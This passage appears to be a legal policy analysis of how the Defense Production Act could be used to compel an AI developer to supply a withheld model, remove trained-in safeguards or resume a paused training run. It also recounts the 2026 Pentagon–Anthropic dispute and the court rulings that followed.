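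This protection from liability does not oblige the government to pay a company's costs. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for US forces in Vietnam, under contracts backed by the Act, settled lawsuits brought by veterans and then sued the government to recover the money. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that section 4557 gives companies a defense when others sue them but no right to reimbursement.

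### Funding, information and voluntary agreements

Under Title III the president can pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments. Congress has set conditions on this spending, but presidents can waive some of them. In October 2026 Trump waived conditions for petroleum production and refining and authorized the Pentagon to make purchases and finance projects, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). The government could use Title III money to encourage an AI developer to cooperate, for instance by paying for its data centers, but the law doesn't force companies to accept the money, so a developer determined to withhold a model could refuse.

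Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to make developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, report on their training runs, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. In these tests, testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Republicans called the requirement overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

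The Biden order didn't require developers to pause training, or to release or hand over a model, but it meant the government would learn about a powerful model and what testers had found, even if the developer never released it. Officials can't demand a model they don't know exists, so a reporting rule makes a later order easier to issue. Trump withdrew the rule, but the power behind it remained in the statute, and a president could write a similar rule.

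Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which companies work together on a defense problem with the government's approval. Competitors that coordinate production or share plans normally risk an antitrust case, but section 4558 gives those that follow an approved agreement a legal defense. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump delegated this power to the defense secretary in June 2026 to speed up munitions production during the war with Iran. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* adds that the administration had spent nine months preparing the step.

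Developers that wanted to pause together could in theory ask for the same protection, since an agreement among rivals to slow down might also raise antitrust problems. But the president would first have to find a threat to national defense that the agreement would help address, so an administration that saw a slowdown as a threat would not approve one.

### How often has the government used compulsion?

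The government constantly uses the priorities power, mostly for ordinary defense purchases. During the Korean War, it used the allocations power to divide aluminum, copper and other scarce materials between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein cites, has documented that the government has hardly used that power since. Baker says its broad wording is the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

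The main exception is the COVID-19 pandemic. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I to steer medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic needs. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocations power to restrict exports of scarce masks and gloves. But these were physical goods that companies already made and sold, and few people disputed the emergency, so the pandemic is weak evidence of what a court would allow if a president used the power to set new terms for an unwilling software company.

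Most other recent uses have involved money or cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists uses for the war in Ukraine and clean energy under Biden, and for domestic minerals and energy under Trump. The small number of compulsory orders probably understates how much the Act matters. Baker points out that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation because both sides know the authority exists.

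### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress has recently done so for a few months at a time. They lapsed on 30 September 2025. In November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, and in December it extended them to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law now extends them to 11 December 2026, under section 2004 of the bill as printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

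The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it was due to expire within days. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Congress faced the same deadline for funding the government and had not yet agreed on the main spending totals. Another short extension seems likely, since the Act has wide support as a defense tool and Congress has renewed it dozens of times. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it by five years.

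If Congress missed the deadline, only some of the Act's powers would stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 lapse, covers contracts already under way.

| Power | Effect of a lapse |
|---|---|
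| New rated contracts and new allocations (section 4511) | Stop, except for the powers over domestic energy supplies, which Congress protected from expiry in 1975 |
| Rated contracts already awarded | Continue. Agencies can arguably still place new rated orders under framework contracts that already carry a rating |
| Title III funding | No new commitments, but existing ones continue |
| Title VII information gathering | Subject to the expiry date |
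| Voluntary agreements (section 4558) | Continue |
| Liability shield (section 4557) | Continues |
| Limit on compelled work on chemical and biological weapons (section 4514) | Continues |

If the Act lapsed, a developer that already had a rated framework contract with the Pentagon might still receive binding orders, but a developer without one could not receive a rated contract under the Act.

The Pentagon could also fall back on an older law. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which has no expiry date, lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" that the armed forces need. Refusing carries a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, which is higher than under the DPA, and the president may take possession of the company's plant. When the DPA lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President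 George H. W. Bush relied on this law and related ones to keep giving military orders priority. Congress wrote the section with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would treat access to an AI model as an article or a material.

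## Could the Act force a developer to resume training or hand over a withheld model?

Officials could make several different demands of an AI developer under the DPA, and their legal case weakens as the demands grow. Priority access to a model the developer already sells is the easiest to defend, and access to the same model without the developer's usage restrictions is harder. Officials could also ask the developer to hand over a finished model it has declined to release, supply a model without its trained-in safeguards, or resume a training run it has halted.

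Rozenshtein asks two questions about such demands. The first is whether the Act lets the government make a company provide a product it doesn't currently make, or only redirect existing products on new terms. The second is whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one. If the product exists, the government can rely on the allocations power and its broad language about conditions. If it is new, the government has to show that the Act covers products a company doesn't already make, which Congress never clearly settled.

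Rozenshtein was writing about the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, so he applied these questions to removing usage restrictions and to forced retraining. He did not discuss withheld models or halted training runs, so conclusions drawn by extending his reasoning to them are less certain.

| Demand | Promise at stake | Does the product exist? | Who has the better legal case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model on sale | None | Yes | The government, clearly |
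| The same model without usage restrictions | Usage restrictions | Disputed | The government, narrowly |
| A finished model the developer has withheld | Non-deployment commitment | The model exists, but the developer has never sold it | Uncertain |
| A model without its trained-in safeguards | Safeguards in the developer's framework | Probably not | The developer |
| Resumption of a halted training run | Pause commitment | No | The developer, more clearly |

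### Does the Act cover products a company does not make?

The Act lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds "capable" of performing them. A government lawyer would stress "capable", since a company can be capable of making something it has never made. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, thinks this provision supports either side. It covers performance "under contracts or orders", and "under" implies that a contract already exists. But the later words about acceptance could apply to any new order.

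Officials at FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the broad view that companies must accept new contracts even for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker responds that if Congress intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The pandemic didn't settle the question. General Motors and Ford didn't ordinarily make ventilators, but they worked with companies that did, and Merck made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under license. Baker's impression is that officials resolved the question case by case.

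Commerce's rules for rated orders help developers by letting a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Rozenshtein thinks this partially supports the narrower reading. The support is only partial because Commerce can direct otherwise. The government could even argue that Commerce would have no reason to reserve this override if the Act never allowed such orders. The developer would answer that a department can't give itself a power that Congress withheld.

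A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency claim vast power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, opposed Biden's AI reporting order on similar grounds, arguing that the Act's text and history confine it to tangible supply and production crises. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* adds that the Congress of the 1950s almost certainly did not intend to give the president control over technologies like AI. These objections would be stronger against an order to hand over a model than against an order to report on one.

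The government has a good reply because Congress plainly authorized some compulsion of private companies. Rozenshtein calls the DPA an explicit statute for directing the economy. The National Taxpayers Union quotes Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" while Congress was considering whether to renew it. He meant this as a warning, but the government could quote him to show that lawmakers knew how broad the Act was and kept it anyway. By Baker's count, Congress has reauthorized it 53 times.

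Biden's use of the Act also makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. A court would more likely accept that it does and then limit what the government can compel. If the court found that the Act did not authorize an order, the president would need another statute. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, points to the *Youngstown* framework for judging presidential power. The framework comes from a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

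### Priority access to a model already on sale

The Pentagon uses its Title I powers more than 300,000 times a year, according to Baker. AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. A rated order would put the Pentagon's requests at the front of the queue.

The developer could object if the Pentagon used a rated order to get more than it needs or to get it earlier than it needs it, since Commerce's rules, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, forbid both. But the developer would have no good ground for refusing the order outright.

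The same rules forbid a supplier from imposing terms on the government that differ from those for comparable unrated orders. The Pentagon would therefore get the same service as other customers, including the usage restrictions. Priority access does not conflict with a promise to pause or withhold, because the developer has already released the model. At most, heavy military use could take up chips the developer had meant for research.

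### The same model without usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon was most likely demanding this from Anthropic in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the Act to get the software even if the company didn't agree.

The government would argue that it is asking only for different terms of sale, because the model has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract permits. The priorities power is poorly suited to getting those terms, because a company may normally reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The allocations power suits the government better because of its language about conditions. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* requires companies to accept every allocation order and, unlike the rules for rated orders, lists no grounds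 for rejection.

Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the product, and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them.

Commerce's allocation rules give the developer two more arguments. Allocation is a fallback for when rated orders fall short, so a developer willing to sell the Pentagon as much access as the Pentagon wants could argue that there is no shortage. The government would have to answer that the supply of unrestricted access is zero, but that answer treats unrestricted access as a separate service, which the government needs to deny. The rules also forbid a supplier to impose terms that differ from those it used before the order, and the developer could argue that the rule implies its old terms will continue.

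Anthropic's history weakens its case somewhat. Lee, Loring and Ryan point out that it had already developed Claude Gov, a version adapted for national security work with fewer restrictions, and that its government terms permitted some uses it prohibited for civilian customers. If the terms vary by customer, it is harder for Anthropic to claim that they define the product. Anthropic could answer that its government terms still included limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

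According to Rozenshtein, Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. Rozenshtein's view seems right if a judge starts from the statute, but the developer has a stronger case if the judge holds Commerce to its own rules on shortages.

### A finished model that the developer has withheld

The developer could meet this demand without designing or training anything, because the model is already on its servers, and its staff may be using it every day. The Act's definition of "materials", as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes products, components and items of supply, along with technical information needed to use them. The government could argue that a model's weights fit this definition. It could also cite the Act's findings in the U.S. Code, where Congress accepted that defense may require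 "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use". A model in use inside a company is arguably in ordinary use, so handing it to the government would divert it.

The developer can argue that a model is not a product until someone offers it for sale, and that an order for a model it has never supplied to anyone is for "an item not supplied". It can also cite the ground for rejecting orders for items a company makes only for its own use, which seems to fit this situation closely.

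Selling limited access to a few customers would weaken that defense considerably. Under the same rule, a supplier that has sold some of the items must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. If the developer sold monitored access to its biology model to ten trusted laboratories last year, the Pentagon could claim at least a comparable amount of access. Its claim to the weights would be weaker, because the developer sold no one a copy of them. The defense also applies only if the supplier "does not discriminate among customers", so supplying the laboratories and refusing the Pentagon would be risky.

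The developer could also argue that the model is unfinished, like an aircraft that hasn't passed its safety tests, because it lacks the safeguards the developer normally builds and tests. The government could reply that it will take the model as it is, and that the Act covers components as well as finished products.

In August 2026 the Commerce Department issued a compulsory allocation directive on scrap minerals, which runs until August 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). US companies that sell tungsten scrap or black mass (the powder left after shredding old batteries) must send all of their monthly sales to US buyers unless they get an exception, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In 2021 Baker expected companies to argue that the allocations power had lapsed through disuse, but that argument is much weaker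 now that the government has issued this directive. Still, the directive only governs who may buy what a company sells, and doesn't make a company sell something it has chosen to keep.

In the running example, the Act's limit on biological weapons work would probably not protect the developer for long. The developer could argue that the limit covers a model with this ability, whatever the Pentagon's stated purpose. Even if a court agreed, Commerce's rules would let the defense secretary authorize his own department's order.

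The government's case for obtaining a withheld model is therefore weaker than for a model already on sale, because it must override an ordinary business decision not to sell, but stronger than for a retrained model, because the withheld model already exists. By default, the developer can reject the order. If Commerce removes that right, the outcome depends on whether a judge thinks "acceptance" of an order can include selling something the company has deliberately kept off the market.

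### Removing safeguards trained into the model

Developers train models to decline certain requests, and changing a contract won't remove that behavior. Other safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, run outside the model, so a demand for access without them is closer to a dispute over usage restrictions. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* described the Pentagon's threat in February as an attempt to make Anthropic train a Claude that would obey military orders, which would be a harder demand than unfiltered access.

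The government would rely on the statutory definition of "services", which in FindLaw's text of *50 U.S.C. § 4552* includes any effort needed for the "development" or use of "a critical technology item". Retraining a model could be described that way. Claude Gov would also help the government, because it shows that Anthropic already adapts models for national security customers.

The definition determines what counts as a service, but the government would still have to show that it can make a company perform one it doesn't offer. Lee, Loring and Ryan argue that removing safeguards produces "a fundamentally different system" whose behavior in high-stakes settings is unpredictable. Their piece is legal commentary and reports no experiments, and Claude Gov suggests that a developer can loosen some restrictions without starting again. Even so, the developer would have to do new work to create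 a model that didn't exist before. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does.

He finds the closest parallel in the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their procedures. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

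The parallel is of limited help to developers because one magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the FBI had no statute that expressly let it compel production, whereas the Pentagon would have the DPA. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal position than the FBI did, but that courts may still be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

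A developer would probably add a First Amendment claim. If its training decisions are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decision about what to print, forcing it to remove its safeguards would make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic decisions about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. Commentators disagree about whether training an AI model qualifies. The government could respond that it is buying a tool, and that nobody would mistake a model on a classified network for the developer's own speech.

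The First Amendment claim seems weaker for a withheld model, because handing over finished weights privately doesn't require the developer to create a new message. The developer could still argue that it has a right not to publish. For retraining, the First Amendment gives a court another reason to read the Act narrowly, and a cautious judge might prefer to do that rather than decide the constitutional question.

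### Resuming a halted training run

A developer that halts a training run has the chips, data and staff to continue, so the president could easily find it "capable" of the work. Training is also part of the company's ordinary business, and the definition of services expressly includes development. The government's case would be most persuasive in an emergency. Baker thinks officials should generally hold the allocations power in reserve, but suggests they might appropriately use it if another country achieved an AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive security advantage.

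The developer would argue that training a new frontier model is "a service not performed" under Commerce's rules. Its staff train models for the company's own purposes, and no customer can buy that training.

The equivalent rules at other departments offer some support for taking those words literally. The Agriculture and Transportation Departments' versions, both in the eCFR, let a company reject an order for "a service not capable of being performed". Under that wording, a company that could do the work would have to do it, whereas Commerce's wording protects a company that could do the work but doesn't. The government might answer that the difference is only a matter of drafting, or that a company that trained models last month does perform that service. But the developer would have paused on purpose, and the order would exist only to reverse that decision.

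The order would also be hard to write. Under Commerce's rules, "as soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date, so the Pentagon would have to name one. The developer could say that it can't know when a training run will produce a model with the abilities the Pentagon wants, or that its earliest delivery date must include time to build safeguards. Officials would probably see the second answer as a way of refusing.

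The major questions doctrine, the Apple rulings and the First Amendment claim all favor the developer more strongly in a dispute over resuming training than in one over a finished model, because the government would be asking a court to approve compelled research on a new technology under a Korean War law.

Even a government that won in court would depend on the researchers, who would be free to resign. Baker recalls that Google employees balked at working on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. The government would also struggle to hire replacements. Baker wrote that a first-year computer science PhD could make as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company, while a special hiring power in the Act allowed salaries of at most $207,000. A large walkout might also let the developer argue that it was no longer capable of the work. Staff who stayed could work slowly or without much imagination,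 and officials would struggle to prove it.

But the government may not need to force the developer's engineers to resume. A halted run normally leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The government could demand that copy and argue, as it would for a withheld model, that it already exists. Commerce could also issue a directive diverting the developer's facilities, which might include its data centers, from one use to another. A willing rival laboratory could then finish the training. The cooperation between Merck and Johnson & Johnson is a rough model, but Johnson & Johnson had licensed its vaccine, whereas the developer would be resisting. The rival's engineers would also have to learn how the original run worked, perhaps without help from the people who designed it.

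A developer's promise to pause training is therefore better protected against an order to resume than against an order to give someone else the means to finish the training.

### An order for a withheld model, step by step

Suppose Congress has renewed the Act, and on 1 March 2027 the Pentagon sends the developer in the running example a DO-rated order. The Pentagon wants the biology model's weights on its classified network by 30 April. The defense secretary has signed the authorization for work related to biological weapons. The developer has never sold the model.

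The developer has 15 working days to reply, until 22 March. If the order carried a DX rating, it would have until 15 March. It rejects the order in writing, explaining that it doesn't supply the model and makes it only for its own use. It also offers the Pentagon monitored access on its own servers, though the offer might weaken its claim that the model isn't available.

If the Pentagon still wants the weights, it asks Commerce to step in, and Commerce directs the developer to accept the order despite the usual grounds for rejection. Asking Commerce for an exception would not by itself suspend the order, so the developer must either refuse or comply under protest. It can go to court in either case.

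If the developer refuses an order, it keeps the model during the legal dispute. The government can ask a federal district court to enforce the order, and the developer can raise its objections there. But willfully violating the Act is a crime, so executives would be relying on a court to accept that the order was invalid, or that an honest mistake about the law wasn't willful.

If the developer complies under protest, as Bullock expects, it would seek a temporary restraining order, which briefly stops the government until a judge can hear more. Federal courts can issue injunctions in disputes under the Act, and Baker regards this power as one of the Act's main safeguards against government overreach. The judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair, and how much the delay would hurt the government and the public.

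On the first point, the developer could cite the unclear wording on new products, and the government could cite the breadth of the president's powers. Neither would have much case law to rely on. Baker notes a surprising lack of litigation under the Act, with most of the main cases dating from the 1950s. On the public interest, the government would argue military need, perhaps with classified evidence the developer couldn't see. The developer would argue that the model is dangerous, but the tests behind that claim might not be decisive, and making the argument would risk disclosing trade secrets and how far its research had progressed.

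The developer's best argument is probably that handing over the weights would itself cause it harm, but it has to sue before 30 April to use that argument. Complying first and suing afterwards works well enough for priority access, because a judge can end the arrangement at any time. If the developer did the same with weights, it would give up most of what it was suing to protect.

### Can delivery be undone?

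If the Pentagon uses the model on the developer's servers, the developer can end access the day it wins its case, but it can't take back what officials have already learned from the model's answers. In the biology example, a single set of instructions could be the most dangerous thing the model ever produced, so even a few days of access might do much of the harm the developer feared.

Weights are much harder to recover. A judge could order the Pentagon to return or delete them and to stop using anything it had built with them. But officials can easily copy a file, and the developer can't inspect a classified network for backups, copies held by contractors or copies stolen by spies. The Pentagon might also have used the model's output to train another system. A court could punish officials for defying its order, but only if someone discovered the violation.

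Even a generous payment would be a poor substitute for getting the weights back, because the developer withheld the model to limit who could use it. Baker says nothing in the Act requires a company to accept less than fair market value, but he calls the method for setting that value in an emergency opaque. A model that has never been on sale also has no market price.

The developer might also have no protection from lawsuits if a model it had argued was too dangerous to release escaped and caused harm. Baker thinks the Act's liability shield does not cover torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and that the risk of liability is greater for new technology or products a company doesn't ordinarily make.

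If a judge won't block the order completely, the developer could ask for conditions that keep the case from becoming moot. Until the court rules, the Pentagon might use the model on an isolated system that the developer still controls, with a full record of requests and no copies of the weights. Officials who need only the model's answers would find these conditions harder to oppose than a complete block.

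If a developer were forced to resume training, a court could later order the run to stop again, but the model would by then be more capable than when the developer paused. The developer would have to keep the model, delete it or defend it against the next order.

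## What happened when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic to get its Claude models without two usage restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government punished it under procurement law instead. The dispute did not involve a commitment to pause training or withhold a model.

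### Two restrictions

Much of the story is public because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after the Pentagon vetted it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

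On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. On Claude Gov, they only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The Pentagon's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two prohibitions and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

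In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, arguing that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

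On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. They had 180 days, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Anthropic's existing contract did not comply. The disagreement then became public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying he would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

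### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a procurement-law finding that bars a company from defense contracting on security grounds. Or he might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

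Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He opened his reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by stressing Anthropic's existing work for the military and noting that it was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted, and called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

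That evening Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell posted the department's position, which Security Management quotes. He said the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

If Parnell's account was sincere, the two sides mostly disagreed about who should decide, at least on weapons. But a promise to stay within the law would have given Anthropic little assurance because, as Security Management points out, the limits on autonomous weapons were largely the Pentagon's own policies, which it could change. The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight, but Anthropic told Fortune (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026) that the new language made "virtually no progress" and included legalese that would let officials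 disregard the safeguards at will.

### A ban instead of an order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies were removing Claude.

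Neither man mentioned the DPA in his post. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favor of something more dramatic.

Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. This was the closest the government came to ordering Anthropic to supply a model. But Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover, so the dispute never tested whether the government could force it to. The military did keep using Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that US strikes on Iran relied on Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban.

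### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had said he had other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own contract for classified use the day after he moved against Anthropic. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, OpenAI said it had three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

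There is some debate about how much OpenAI's contract restricts the Pentagon. The language OpenAI published may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties the restrictions to existing law and to Pentagon policies that the government can change at any time. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the agreed protections "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

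If OpenAI's red lines are as strong as Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished one company for terms it accepted from another. If they are weaker, the Pentagon objected to restrictions it could not change itself. The second explanation better fits Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations.

OpenAI's agreement also made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the Pentagon. If a developer withheld a model far ahead of its rivals', the Pentagon could not buy a substitute, and officials would have more reason to carry out a DPA threat.

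### What the designation does

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, out of concern that a global technology industry left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hegseth found that Claude posed a significant risk, that removing it was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts.

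| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Notice to the company | None required | Normally 30 days, but Hegseth cited an urgent national security interest |
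| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Critics thought Hegseth had gone well beyond the law. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that "adversary", next to words like "sabotage", means someone acting with hostile intent. Anthropic had openly negotiated a contract term, which the Pentagon knew about when it signed. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of either law, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

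They objected even more strongly to the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Under section 3252, the Pentagon can at most tell a contractor not to use a company as a subcontractor on a national security system. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, from selling Anthropic the cloud computing it needs to operate. Congress passed a law to impose similar restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei. Trump's government-wide order had no apparent basis in any statute.

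Endrias and Rozenshtein accepted that the Pentagon had a real concern about reliability, since a vendor that can restrict uses during a military operation creates a weak point. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from a competitor.

### The ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

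Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. In it he wrote that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". Lin also used the DPA threat against the government, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

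Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, partly because it could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, but Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government no longer claimed otherwise. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk and that section 3252 did not authorize the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

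Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had violated the separation of powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin made her injunction permanent and refused even the short administrative stay the government requested.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue in public for its restrictions. It does not give the company a right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose its vendor. This part of the decision would be less help to a developer that quietly refused to supply a model and then lost its contracts.

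### The ruling against Anthropic

The FASCSA case went to the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) attributes the order to Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the Pentagon reconsidered and reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic challenged that decision too.

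On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas, joined by Rao, based much of the decision on the word "manipulate". According to the National Law Review, the majority thought that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

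According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might fail when needed. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and let it contest the decision. On the First Amendment, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

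The two courts could reach different results because the laws are worded differently. But they also disagreed about why the government had acted and described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin treated the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. The D.C. Circuit pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. In the incident Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov.

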